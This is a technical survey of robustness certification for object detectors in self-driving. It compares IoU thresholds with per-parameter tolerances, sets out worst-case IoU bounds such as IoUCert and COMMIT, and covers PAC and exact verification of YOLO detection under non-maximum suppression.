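For vehicles in Waymo's data, CenterPoint's stability scores were 85.3% for position, 90.7% for size and 92.9% for heading. Our car would get the same position score if its box slid 36 cm lengthwise or 14 cm sideways relative to the car, and the same heading score if the box turned by about 3°. For pedestrians, CenterPoint scored 73.3%, 88.6% and 75.0%. PointPillars scored about the same as CenterPoint for vehicle heading, at 91.6%, but only 57.9% for pedestrian heading. A single IoU between the boxes in the two frames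 would combine changes in position, size and heading into one number. Wang and colleagues also found no clear link between stability and accuracy. The most accurate vehicle detector in their comparison was less stable than several less accurate ones.

### The case for separate tolerances

An engineer can use a tolerance specification directly. If the certificate guarantees that the centre is within 20 cm of its true position, a planner can leave 20 cm more room.

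A bound on the centre also limits the error in estimated speed. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) built a simulated self-driving system that estimates a vehicle's speed from the centres of its last two boxes. At ten scans a second, if each centre is off by at most 20 cm lengthwise, the speed is off by at most 4 m/s. An IoU of 0.7 allows each centre to be off by 79 cm even when the size and heading are right, so the speed could be off by about 16 m/s. Real trackers smooth over many scans and would have smaller errors, but their designers also need a bound in metres.

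Tolerances also limit heading error explicitly. Suppose a planner predicts that a car at 10 m/s will continue in the direction its box faces. After two seconds, a heading error of 10° puts the predicted position 3.5 m to the side, about a lane's width. A minimum IoU of 0.7 would allow a sideways error of 5.7 m, or a prediction in the opposite direction, because reversing a box's heading doesn't change its IoU.

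The main objection is that somebody has to choose all these bounds for every class of object. *ApolloCar3D* (2018), a benchmark for recognising cars in camera images, accepts a prediction only if its shape, position and rotation are all within their thresholds, and it repeats the test at ten levels, from 2.8 m and 30° down to 0.1 m and 3°. The nuScenes paper calls this approach "complex, arbitrary and unintuitive". That benchmark has 30 thresholds, and a certificate needs only one for each of a box's seven numbers, but seven thresholds per class are still a lot to justify.

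The accuracy of the reference box also limits how tight a tolerance can usefully be. At *ApolloCar3D*'s stricter named setting, which allows errors of up to 1.4 m and 15°, people labelling the images by hand scored 49.5 out of 100, mainly because they mixed up the 66 points they had to mark on each car. Drawing simple boxes on laser scans should therefore give better labels. Even so, a certificate that a box is within 5 cm of the true box means little if two annotators would differ by 10 cm.

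Fixed tolerances don't scale with the object either. A lengthwise error of 30 cm is a fifteenth of our car's length but a third of a pedestrian's. *ApolloCar3D* has a second version of its test that sets the position threshold as a percentage of the distance to the car. One could also set tolerances as percentages of the object's size, though they would be somewhat harder to read.

Finally, tolerances limit each error separately, even when errors offset each other. In the example from Wang and colleagues, the turned box overlaps the other box more, but a heading tolerance of 2° would reject it. Tolerances can also accept boxes whose faces are very differently placed. With tolerances of 30 cm on the centre and 60 cm on the length, a box for our car could pass with its centre 30 cm too far back and its length 60 cm too short or too long. The rear face would be exactly right if the box were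 too short, but 60 cm out if it were too long. IoU would barely distinguish the two boxes either, at 0.87 for the short one and 0.88 for the long one.

### The case for a minimum IoU

A minimum IoU is a single number, and the error it allows scales with the object's size. Any error in position or size lowers the IoU unless another error compensates, so nobody has to decide how many centimetres of length error count as much as one degree of heading error. Waymo's benchmark also uses a minimum IoU, so a detector's certified score is easy to compare with its ordinary one.

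Besides allowing reversed headings, a minimum IoU of 0 doesn't limit how far away the predicted box can be. IoU is 0 whenever two boxes don't overlap, so a box that ends just behind the car's rear bumper scores the same as a box in the next street. If a certificate's lowest possible IoU is 0, the perturbed box might be 2 m or 200 m away. A bound on the centre would still distinguish these cases.

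IoU also penalises distant objects heavily when the sensor's error grows with distance, as *ToosiCubix* points out for cameras. A 2% error in the distance to a car straight ahead is 40 cm at 20 m, which gives an IoU of 0.84, and 1.6 m at 80 m, which gives 0.48. For camera-only detectors, Waymo's *LET-3D-AP* (2022) corrects errors in distance up to a given tolerance before computing the IoU. LiDAR measures distance much more accurately, so the problem matters less for point clouds.

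Kaul and colleagues tried to measure how many useful boxes IoU rejects. They compared predicted and true boxes by the corners nearest the self-driving car. An IoU threshold of 0.7 rejected 47% of the car boxes and 75% of the pedestrian boxes that passed their corner test. These figures overstate the problem, because the test accepts car boxes whose near corners are up to 2.5 m off, more than half the length of our car, and because the usual IoU threshold for pedestrians is 0.5.

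There is a little evidence on which measure better predicts how well a car drives. Schreier and colleagues ran 16 detectors in their simulated system and compared each detector's benchmark scores with its driving score. The nuScenes score had a correlation of 0.85 with the driving score, and average precision at an IoU of 0.7 had a correlation of 0.81. Without the separate errors for centre, size, heading and speed, the nuScenes score's correlation was still 0.82. A score that combined IoU with heading accuracy had a correlation of 0.74.

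This slightly favours centre distance and counts against a strong emphasis on heading. However, the 16 detectors were eight designs at two stages of training, which is too few to separate 0.85 from 0.81 with any confidence. All of them were tested with the same planner, and the speed estimate didn't use heading. The study measured average performance, whereas a certificate concerns the worst case.

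The two can be used together, and research on object pose routinely reports both. *Diff9D* (2025), for example, gives the share of objects with an IoU above 0.5 or 0.75 and the share whose rotation and translation errors are both within set limits, such as 5° and 2 cm.

### Which specification implies the other

Tolerances on all seven numbers always imply some minimum IoU, although it may be zero. Suppose the heading is exact, the centre may be off by 20 cm lengthwise and 10 cm in the other two directions, and the length, width and height have the same tolerances of 20, 10 and 10 cm. The worst box for our car is at the edge of every tolerance, with all three dimensions too small:

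$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{4.2 \times 1.65 \times 1.35}{12.15 + 10.23 - 9.36} = 0.72$$

Every box within these tolerances therefore meets the 0.7 IoU threshold. A heading tolerance makes the calculation harder, because the overlap of two boxes at an angle to each other is an irregular shape.

The limits in the table above can't all be used as tolerances at once. A box that is off by 0.79 m lengthwise, 0.32 m sideways and 0.26 m vertically has an IoU of only 0.39. To guarantee an IoU of 0.7, the tolerances have to be set together, and tightening one allows another to be looser.

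In the other direction, a minimum IoU limits the space that the box fills. The shared volume can't exceed the smaller box, and the combined volume can't be less than the larger one, so

$$\tau \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(b')}{\mathrm{vol}(b)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}$$

With a minimum IoU of 0.7, the predicted box around our car must have a volume between 8.5 and 17.4 m³, compared with 12.15 m³ for the true box. The overlap between the two boxes must also be at least 70% of the volume of each.

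The individual numbers can vary much more. If everything else is right, the length can be anything from 3.15 m to 6.43 m. At 6.43 m, the extra 1.93 m can all be at one end, which puts the centre 0.96 m off, more than the 0.79 m that a box of the right size could move.

Even an IoU of 1 doesn't determine the seven numbers. Four descriptions give the same solid: the correct one, the same box facing backwards, and two with the length and width swapped and the heading off by 90° in either direction. In one of the swapped descriptions, our car is 1.8 m long and 4.5 m wide, so the length and width are each wrong by 2.7 m even though the IoU is 1.

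For a car, also requiring the heading to be within 45° of the reference removes most of this ambiguity. A reversed box then fails the heading test, and a box with its sides swapped fails either that test or the IoU threshold. The 90° rule from the ONCE benchmark would not be enough, since a swapped box with a heading error of 85° could pass it. With the 45° limit, an IoU of at least 0.7 keeps the car's heading within 16.5° when the centre and size are right. A pedestrian needs an explicit heading tolerance, because the IoU threshold allows every heading.

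Such a condition may not require a new method. In COMMIT, Huang and colleagues certify IoU by computing a lower and an upper bound for each of the seven numbers, including heading, and then deriving the minimum IoU from them. Their main results give only the share of scenes that reach an IoU threshold, although the same calculation yields the bounds in metres and degrees.

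## How is the lowest possible IoU computed from bounds on the box?

Methods that certify boxes usually start with coordinate intervals, which are certified lower and upper bounds on each number that describes the box. The intervals can come from median smoothing or from passing a range of inputs through the network. To certify a minimum IoU, the method must then find the lowest IoU with the reference box among all the boxes that the intervals allow. If this worst-case IoU is above the threshold, every perturbed box passes.

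This last step is geometry and doesn't involve the detector. It is easy when every allowed box has the same heading as the reference box, but much harder when the heading can vary. In that case, a crude calculation can make a good set of intervals look useless.

### Boxes with the same heading

The reference box is the footprint of the car from the last section, 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. If the rear edge of the predicted box starts behind the car and moves forward while the other three edges stay fixed, the overlap doesn't change at first and the union shrinks, so the IoU rises. It peaks when the rear edges of the two boxes line up.

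After that the box starts to lose overlap. The union may shrink as well, so it takes a short calculation to show that the IoU falls. Let the predicted box have width *W*, and let the overlap have length *s* and width *v*. Moving the edge forward by a small distance δ removes *v*δ from the overlap, which is the fraction δ/*s* of it. It removes (*W* − *v*)δ from the union. The union is at least *sW*, so it shrinks by at most the fraction

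$$\frac{(W-v)\,\delta}{sW} = \frac{\delta}{s}\Big(1-\frac{v}{W}\Big)$$

This is less than δ/*s*. The overlap shrinks faster than the union, and the IoU falls.

As one edge of the box moves and the others stay fixed, the IoU rises and then falls, so its lowest value over that edge's interval is at one of the two ends. This is true of each edge, wherever the others are, so at least one box with the lowest possible IoU has all four edges at the ends of their intervals. Chiang and colleagues therefore compute the IoU of 16 boxes, one for each combination of ends, and take the lowest. A 3D box with a known heading also has a top and a bottom face, which makes 64 combinations.

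The one exception is when the intervals for the front and rear edges overlap. They then allow a box of zero length, so the worst-case IoU is zero.

Suppose a car measures 4.5 by 1.8 m, and the predicted box's front and rear edges can each be off by 20 cm and its sides by 10 cm. The smallest allowed box is 4.1 by 1.6 m and has an IoU of 6.56/8.10, or 0.81. The largest is 4.9 by 2.0 m and has an IoU of 0.83. The other 14 boxes with every edge at one of its limits have IoUs between 0.81 and 0.83, so the worst-case IoU is 0.81.

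This short search is sometimes unnecessary. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) gives formulas for a simple case in which the boxes share one corner and the error is too small to move an edge past the matching edge of the reference box. The worse end of each interval is then known in advance. For example, if the predicted box is too small in both directions, the IoU is lowest when the box is as small as the bounds allow.

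### What interval arithmetic loses

Without the corner argument, one could bound the IoU using interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every operation in a formula. For example, if A and B are intervals, the lower bound of A − B is the smallest value in A minus the largest in B, and the upper bound is the largest value in A minus the smallest in B. The resulting interval always contains the true answer, but it can be much too wide.

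In the example above, the overlap is between 6.56 and 8.10 m² and the area of the predicted box is between 6.56 and 9.80 m². Interval arithmetic gives this lower bound on the IoU:

$$\frac{6.56}{8.10 + 9.80 - 6.56} = 0.58$$

The true minimum is 0.81. The calculation gives a lower value because it combines the overlap of the smallest box with the area of the largest, and no single box has both.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much this matters. VerifIoU first uses an existing verification tool to bound the four edges of the predicted box, and then computes the worst-case IoU from the corners. They compared it with a baseline that used interval arithmetic for the second step. (Their printed formula for the baseline adds the overlap in the denominator where it should subtract it. With that formula even a perfect box would score only 1/3, so the code must have used the right sign.)

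On runway images with a small amount of white noise, the baseline certified 25.0% of the boxes at an IoU of 0.5, and the corner method certified 97.2% from the same intervals. The corner method also raised the share from 77.8% to 94.4% for one range of brightness changes, and from 69.1% to 82.5% for one range of contrast changes. It took longer than interval arithmetic, but both took negligible time compared with bounding the network's output.

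Tight intervals matter at least as much as exact geometry. In the white-noise test, a looser method of bounding the network reduced the corner method's 97.2% to 8.3%. The loosest method, plain interval arithmetic through the whole network, never certified a box.

### IoUCert and the network's raw outputs

The small networks in those tests output the edges of a box directly. SSD and YOLOv3 output corrections to a template box, called offsets. SSD multiplies the offset for the centre by a constant and the template's width, then adds the result to the template's centre. To get the width of the box, it multiplies the template's width by an exponential of another offset. A verification tool bounds the offsets, so these bounds must be converted into a bound on the IoU.

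Converting the offset bounds into bounds on the centre and size, and then into separate bounds on the edges, is the obvious method, but the second conversion loses information. Suppose a box's centre is within 0.5 m of the correct position along one axis, and its length is between 4 and 6 m. The rear edge is then between 1.5 and 3.5 m behind the correct centre, and the front edge is between 1.5 and 3.5 m ahead of it. Taken separately, these intervals allow a box only 3 m long, although the length is known to be at least 4 m. If the reference box is 5 m long and everything else is exact, the edge intervals give a worst-case IoU of 0.6, while the true worst case is 0.8.

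Brückner and colleagues avoid this loss with a change of variables. Write *a* for the rear edge and *b* for the front edge. Their sum is twice the centre and their difference is the length, so the bounds in the example become

$$-1 \le a + b \le 1, \qquad 4 \le b - a \le 6$$

On a graph of *a* against *b*, the allowed region is a tilted rectangle. The separate edge intervals give the larger upright rectangle around it. The conversion from offsets to centre and size loses nothing, because a larger offset always gives a larger value in each formula.

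It remains to find the lowest and highest IoU on the tilted region. Along each axis of the image, IoUCert considers 13 candidate points:

- the 4 corners of the region
- 8 points where an edge of the predicted box lines up with the matching edge of the reference on a border of the region
- the reference edges themselves, if they lie inside the region

Combining the two axes gives 13 × 13 = 169 boxes. IoUCert discards those that break a constraint, calculates the IoU of the rest, and keeps the lowest and highest values. Brückner and colleagues prove that no other allowed box has an IoU outside this range.

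The corners are enough to find the lowest IoU. As the centre moves with the size fixed, the overlap grows and then shrinks, and so does the IoU. The IoU also rises and then falls as the length grows around a fixed centre. The worst box therefore has its centre and size at the ends of their intervals, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The verifier checks the other points to find the highest IoU, which it uses to prove that an image fails.

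The same reasoning applies to a 3D box with a known heading, which is usually described by its centre and size. The 64 combinations of lower and upper bounds on these six parameters give the exact worst-case IoU without any conversion to faces.

### What IoUCert achieved

Before checking the IoU, IoUCert has to find which boxes the detector might report. It keeps every box that could have the highest confidence score. For example, if one box's score is between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's is between 0.7 and 0.8, either could be higher, so it keeps both. The image is robust if every candidate box meets the IoU threshold and has the right class with a high enough score. If no candidate can meet these conditions, the image is not robust. Otherwise the result is unknown, and the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

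The tested SSD model had about 11 million parameters and the YOLOv3 models had about 9 million. Verification took up to several minutes per image on average. Brückner and colleagues certified YOLOv3 on all 50 test images of 128 by 128 pixels against brightness changes of strength 0.1 on their scale, on 40 at strength 0.5, and on 12 at strength 1.0. They proved that the detector was not robust on the remaining images.

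These results required changing the networks. Many detectors shrink an image by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of pixels. IoUCert's models take the average instead, which is much easier to analyse. With smaller images and a brightness change of 0.3, the verifier certified all 50 images for the averaging version of YOLOv3. For the max-pooling version, it certified only 15 and ran out of time on 33. The two versions had almost the same accuracy.

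The improved IoU bounds made much less difference. Inside the same verifier, they reduced the gap between the upper and lower IoU bounds by 51% to 65% on average compared with the method of Cohen and colleagues. But complete verification took about as long with either method, ranging from 4.8% slower to 5.4% faster with the improved bounds.

Brückner and colleagues explain this with a simple cost formula. Let *n* be the number of cases that the verifier examines with the looser bounds and *k* the number that the tighter bounds let it skip. If each case costs *c* with the tighter bounds, of which Δ*c* is the extra cost of computing them, then

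$$\text{time saved} = k\,c - n\,\Delta c$$

For SSD and a brightness change of 0.05, the tight formula reduced the number of cases the verifier examined from 1,236 to 1,192, which didn't make up for the extra computation. The looser bounds also improve as the verifier splits the problem, because the intervals get narrower. A method that doesn't split can't improve its bounds this way, so it benefits more from a tight formula.

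IoUCert works on 2D images with one object, and its boxes have no heading. It takes the highest-scoring box as the detector's only output. Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality, since a correct output for a single object contains only that box. But, as in COMMIT, this rule ignores any false boxes the detector outputs in addition to the correct one. Brückner and colleagues leave multiple objects and how boxes interact through NMS to future work.

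### Why corner checking fails when the heading varies

IoU doesn't always rise and then fall as a box turns. A square turned by 0° or 90° fills the same space as before, so its IoU with the original is 1 at both ends of that interval. At 45° the two squares overlap in an octagon. If the sides are 1 m long, the octagon has an area of 0.828 m², and

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{0.828}{2 - 0.828} = 0.707$$

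Checking only the ends of the angle interval would certify an IoU of 1 when the true minimum is 0.707. This can happen in practice because pedestrian boxes are nearly square. For a car, checking only the ends of an interval from 0° to 180° would be even more misleading, because a reversed box also has an IoU of 1.

Over a few degrees the ends often are the worst cases, but a certificate needs a proof that nothing worse lies between them.

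### COMMIT's bound for 3D boxes

In COMMIT, Huang and colleagues compute a lower bound on the IoU by bounding the overlap from below and the union from above. Their theorem allows all seven numbers of the box to vary at once. Boxes turn only about the vertical axis, so the overlap of two boxes is the overlap of their footprints times their overlap in height, and the theorem handles these two factors separately.

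**Height.** If the reference has height *h* and the predicted box has height *h′*, their vertical overlap is

$$\min\Big(h,\; h',\; \frac{h+h'}{2}-|z'-z|\Big)$$

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms cover the case where one box's vertical extent lies entirely within the other's. The overlap is smallest when the predicted centre is as far from the reference centre as its interval allows. For a car 1.5 m high whose vertical position can be off by 10 cm, it is 1.4 m.

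If the centre and heading stay fixed, enlarging the predicted box can't reduce the overlap or the union. The smallest allowed box therefore gives a lower bound on the overlap, and the largest gives an upper bound on the union. The rest of the theorem's calculation runs once for each of these two sizes.

**Footprint.** The area of overlap between the predicted footprint and the reference is the predicted footprint's area minus the area that sticks out of the reference. The theorem bounds the area that sticks out by using a shape that contains every footprint the intervals allow. The intervals limit how far forward, back, left and right each of the four corners can go, which gives a small rectangle for each corner. The shape is the convex hull of the four rectangles, which is what a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. Every allowed footprint has its corners inside these rectangles,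 so it lies inside the hull.

A corner can reach its farthest point at an angle inside the heading interval rather than at either end. One front corner of our car is farthest forward, 2.42 m ahead of the centre, when the box turns by 21.8°. If the interval includes that angle, the calculation has to use it.

**The final fraction.** Let *G* be the reference footprint. Underlined sizes are the smallest allowed and overlined sizes the largest, and *F* is the hull for each of the two sizes. With *h*₁ and *h*₂ as the vertical overlaps for the smallest and largest height, the bound is

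$$\mathrm{IoU} \ge \frac{h_1\big(\underline{l}\,\underline{w}-\mathrm{area}(\underline{F}\setminus G)\big)}{lwh+\overline{l}\,\overline{w}\,\overline{h}-h_2\big(\overline{l}\,\overline{w}-\mathrm{area}(\overline{F}\setminus G)\big)}$$

Here *F* \ *G* is the part of the hull outside the reference. If either bracket is negative, the corresponding overlap counts as zero.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from the theorem in one place: it computes the union using the allowed vertical position nearest to the reference, while the theorem uses the farthest. Suppose the box for a 1.5 m tall car may be up to 20 cm too high and is otherwise exact. The theorem gives the correct lowest IoU, 1.3/1.7, or 0.76. The pseudocode gives 0.87, which would be a false certificate, so an implementation should follow the theorem.

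### How loose the bound is

Even a correct lower bound on the IoU can be far below the true minimum. As an example, we consider only our car's footprint and assume that the size is exact, but that the centre may be off by up to 10 cm along each axis and the heading by up to 2°.

A turn of up to 2° either way puts the front-left corner between 2.217 and 2.280 m ahead of the centre and between 0.821 and 0.978 m to its left. The centre's error can shift it by up to 10 cm in each direction, so the corner can be up to 2.380 m ahead of the reference centre and 1.078 m to its left. The other three corners have the same limits in their own directions, so the hull is a rectangle of 4.760 by 2.156 m, with an area of 10.26 m².

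The reference covers 8.10 m² of the hull, which leaves 2.16 m² outside it. The guaranteed overlap is then 8.10 − 2.16 = 5.94 m², and

$$\mathrm{IoU} \ge \frac{5.94}{8.10+8.10-5.94} = 0.58$$

To find the true minimum, we can use the fact that, at any fixed heading, the overlap is smallest when the centre is at a corner of its allowed square. This leaves only the heading to search. The worst box is 10 cm too far forward and 10 cm too far left, and turned 2° to the right. It overlaps the reference by 7.478 m², which gives

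$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{7.478}{16.2-7.478} = 0.857$$

So every allowed box has an IoU of at least 0.857, but the theorem guarantees only 0.58. At a threshold of 0.7, a certificate based on the theorem's bound would fail even though every allowed box exceeds the threshold.

Most of the gap arises because the hull extends past all four sides of the car at once, which a single box of the right size can't do. A box that is too far forward, for example, sticks out at the front but not at the back. The worst box has only 0.62 m² outside the reference, but the theorem subtracts 2.16 m², as if one box could extend past all four sides.

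The small corner rectangles also add some area that no box can reach. The front-left corner is farthest forward when the box turns right and farthest left when it turns left, but its rectangle includes a point that is both that far forward and that far left.

Heading error lowers the bound far more than it lowers the true minimum. Without it, the hull would be 4.7 by 2.0 m and the bound would be 0.72. The 2° error therefore lowers the bound by 0.14. It lowers the true minimum by less than 0.001, because turning a box that is already shifted moves one half of each long edge inwards and the other half outwards, and the two effects almost cancel.

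Uncertain sizes bring back the problem from interval arithmetic, because the theorem combines an overlap and a union that come from different boxes. Suppose the centre and heading are exact, but the length may be off by up to 20 cm and the width by up to 10 cm. The theorem divides the overlap for the smallest box, 7.31 m², by the union for the largest, 8.93 m², which gives a lower bound of 0.82 on the IoU. The true minimum is 0.90.

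### Splitting the intervals

The bound gets tighter as the intervals get narrower, so one remedy is to split each interval in half, compute the bound for each resulting piece, and keep the lowest. Every allowed box belongs to one of these pieces, so the lowest bound holds for all of them. The footprint above has two centre coordinates and a heading, which gives eight pieces. Each piece has a smaller hull, and when a piece contains only boxes that are too far forward, we no longer have to allow for boxes that are too far back.

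The table gives the resulting bounds for the footprint, and for the whole car if its vertical position can also be off by 10 cm:

| Parts per interval | Pieces | Footprint IoU | 3D IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| True minimum | – | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Splitting the vertical interval as well wouldn't help, because the formula for vertical overlap is already exact. At a threshold of 0.7, the 3D certificate fails with one or two parts per interval and succeeds with four.

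Cutting all seven intervals into four parts each would produce 16,384 pieces. But many would pass at an earlier stage, and only the pieces that fail need further cutting. This strategy is called branch and bound. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) uses it with interval arithmetic for a different geometric problem, and IoUCert's verifier uses it on the network itself.

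Huang and colleagues already split the range of angles or distances through which the vehicle moves, but this takes a lot of computation because each step needs its own thousand noisy runs of the detector. Splitting the box intervals needs no new runs, so it could improve an existing certificate with very little extra computation if the intervals were saved. In their rotation tests, the certified share for every detector fell to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, and the loose bound may be part of the reason.

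Even the exact minimum over the intervals can be lower than any IoU that actually occurs, because the intervals bound each number separately. Suppose a perturbation can push the box 10 cm forward or 10 cm to the left, but never both. The lowest IoU that actually occurs is 1.7/1.9, or 0.89, for the sideways shift. The intervals also allow both shifts together, so the computed minimum is 0.86. Splitting the intervals can't close this gap, because they don't record which errors occur together.

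## What does it take to guarantee that an object stays detected?

A bound on a box is useful only if the detector reports a box. A perturbation can also make the detector miss an object entirely, and an existence guarantee rules this out. Stating such a guarantee exactly requires defining when an object counts as reported. This involves four conditions, and published certificates often cover only some of them.

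### Four conditions on one box

An object with true box *t* counts as detected if at least one candidate box meets all of these conditions:

- It has the right class.
- Its confidence score is above the threshold.
- Its IoU with *t* is at least some minimum τ.
- NMS keeps it.

A single box has to meet all four conditions. If one box has a high score and another is in the right place, the object may still be missing from the output.

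Without the class condition, the detector could report a pedestrian as a traffic cone, which a planner would expect to stay put.

Without the score condition, the guarantee can mean almost nothing. Suppose a detector places a car template, 3.9 by 1.6 m, every 32 cm along the ground in both directions. A car of that size facing the same way is always within 16 cm of a template in each direction. Some template therefore has an IoU of at least 0.76 with the car's footprint before the network processes any points.

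COMMIT's detection certificate leaves out the overlap condition. Huang and colleagues compute a lower bound on the highest score of any vehicle box, but that box can be anywhere. A box around a parked van could score 0.9 and satisfy the certificate even if the detector missed the vehicle ahead. Their separate IoU certificate limits where the highest-scoring box can be, so a scene needs both certificates. The fourth condition then holds because NMS never deletes the highest-scoring box of a class.

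A certificate that ignores non-maximum suppression (NMS) can miss cases where a bad box replaces a good one. Suppose one candidate box for a 4.5 m car is 0.5 m too far forward and scores 0.80, and another is 2 m too far forward and scores 0.81. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.80 and 0.38, and their IoU with each other is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS keeps the second box and deletes the first, so the final output loses the good box that was in the raw output.

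An existence guarantee doesn't need a precise box, so the IoU threshold τ can be fairly low. But if τ is 0.5 or lower, one box can count for two objects. For example, if two pedestrians have boxes of the same size that touch side by side, a single box around both has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with each. The specification then also has to require a different box for each object. This isn't necessary when τ is above 0.5, because one box can't share more than half its volume with each of two objects that don't overlap.

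### Certifying a full detector by sampling

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, include all four conditions. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of image detectors. The paper calls the failure "object disappearance" and defines it as

$$\max_{b \,\in\, N(F(x))} \mathrm{IoU}(b,t)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{class}(b)=\mathrm{class}(t)\big] \;<\; \tau$$

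Here *F(x)* is the network's raw output for the image *x*, and *N* applies the score threshold and NMS. The last factor is 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise. If the detector outputs no boxes, the maximum is defined as 0.

The method gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with at least 98% confidence, at most 2% of random perturbations make the detector miss the object.

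To bound the detector's raw output, the method runs the network on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and records the largest change in each output number. These changes set the proportions of a region around the clean output. The method then runs the network on 5,000 new copies and scales the whole region by a single factor so that it just contains all the new outputs. With 99% confidence, at most 1% of perturbations give an output outside this region. Because the second stage fits only one number, the required sample size doesn't grow with the number of outputs, which matters for a detector with 25,200 candidate boxes.

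**Checking NMS.** The method next looks for "safe" candidates. A candidate is safe if two things hold for every output in the region:

1. It has the right class, a high enough score and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
2. No box of the same class that could delete it has an IoU below τ with the true box.

If an object has at least one safe candidate, it will stay detected. NMS keeps either that candidate or a box that outranks and overlaps it, and by the second condition that box is also good enough. In the earlier example, the box with a score of 0.80 is not safe, because NMS can remove it in favor of the box that is 2 m off. If that other box were only 1 m off, its IoU with the true box would be 0.64, and at a threshold of 0.5 the object would still be detected after the swap.

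This step uses an optimisation solver, adds no sampling error and takes 4.9 seconds per object on average. It can reject a robust object because it needs one candidate that is good throughout the region. Suppose two neighbouring candidates both fit a car. Some perturbations give the first a score of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the rest reverse the scores. The detector always finds the car, but the step rejects it because neither candidate scores high under every perturbation.

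The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is less strict than the definition because it tests a candidate only against boxes whose class is uncertain. A badly placed box that is certain to have the right class, like the one in the example, would never count as a threat. An implementation should follow the definition.

**Refining the region.** The region, like separate intervals for the numbers of a box, includes combinations that no perturbation produces. When the solver finds a harmful output, the method uses another 2,000 samples to estimate how far that output is from any the network can produce. It then removes a ball of that radius from the region and checks again. One round of this raised the certified IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, depending on the model and the noise level. Each round also adds to the error probabilities. Liu and colleagues use only one, which lowers the guarantee from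 99% to 98%. If the check still fails, the algorithm returns "unsafe", which means only that it found no certificate.

The NMS check works with any bounds on the raw output, including deterministic ones. Liu and colleagues use deterministic bounds and deterministic refinement for the small runway detector that Cohen and colleagues tested.

### Results, and a cheaper test

The tests covered eight YOLO models and 527 labelled objects in 100 everyday photographs. Each colour value could change by up to 1/255 or 2/255 of its range. To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues drew a million more perturbations for each object and called the object robust if it stayed detected under all of them.

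At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the method certified between 85% and 97% of the robust objects, depending on the model and noise level. At least 98.6% of the certified objects were robust. The few exceptions don't contradict the guarantee, which allows up to 2% of perturbations to cause a failure. For the largest YOLO11 model, the method certified about 71% of all labelled objects at the lower noise level and 62% at the higher one. Many of the rest could not be certified because they failed under random noise, as 137 of the 527 objects did at the lower level and 148 did at the higher one.

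The method needs 37,000 samples per object. Liu and colleagues calculate that an older sampling method would need more than 11 million for the same guarantee, because it fits a separate bound for each of the 25,200 candidates. DeepPAC, the method from *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, would need more than 100 million.

This comparison leaves out the much cheaper option of simply testing random perturbations, which works on the complete detector, including NMS. If the object is still there in all of 194 runs, then with 98% confidence at most 2% of perturbations hide it, because

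$$0.98^{194} \approx 0.0199 < 0.02$$

This gives the same formal guarantee with about half a percent of the samples. The longer method adds a margin of safety because it also checks the many outputs in its region that no sample produced. But the size of that margin isn't stated, and the guarantee doesn't include it.

The test that takes less compute would also be easier to use for LiDAR. It requires only a way to draw realistic sensor noise and a count of how often the detector misses the object. The longer method's solver computes overlaps between upright rectangles in an image, so someone would have to extend it to boxes with a heading.

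### What if the perturbation is not random?

Brückner and colleagues, whose IoUCert gives deterministic proofs, call PAC certificates unsound. A PAC guarantee can allow some harmful perturbations, and an attacker needs only one of them to succeed.

A comparison with attacks suggests this is a real problem. Liu and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack on the same objects and measured the gap between their certified IoU and the lowest IoU the attack reached. The average gap was between 0.39 and 0.53 for every combination of model, noise level and threshold. They treat a smaller gap as a sign of a tighter bound, but these averages don't show which IoU was higher. Either the attack's IoUs were higher, which would make the bounds very loose, or they were lower, which would mean an attacker can push the IoU far below its certified value with perturbations from the same set. The second seems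 more likely, since gradient attacks usually find much worse inputs than random noise does.

Liu and colleagues say they are interested in sensor noise, not attackers. They also argue that demanding robustness to every perturbation often makes a network much less accurate. Even for noise, 2% is a lot, because at ten frames a second it allows one missed frame every five seconds on average. Tracking software can usually bridge a single missed frame but not a long run of them, and a certificate for one frame doesn't show whether the misses would come in runs.

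They also argue that exact proof doesn't scale. For a YOLO network with 640 by 640 pixel images, they estimate that even basic methods of bounding the output may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. They say existing exact tools for detectors handle only two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three linear ones. IoUCert has since gone well beyond that limit, but it still doesn't cover NMS.

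### How far exact proof has come

An annual competition for verification tools includes a small YOLO network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it as a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, about 1/150 of the size of those Liu and colleagues used. It divides each image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, 845 in all. Its designers trained it on adversarial examples, which tends to make a network more robust.

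For each test image, a tool has to prove that at least one box still predicts the object's class with a score above a threshold, whatever the perturbation. The property applies to the raw output, before NMS, and its description includes no minimum IoU. So a tool could prove it for an image in which NMS deletes the only good box.

There were 72 such problems in 2026, with an average time limit of five minutes each. These are the results:

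| Tool | Properties proved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 64 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 |
| PyRAT | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 8 |

No tool found a counterexample to any of the 72. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that bounds the network's output without splitting the problem into cases, so its score suggests most of these proofs need more than the simplest techniques.

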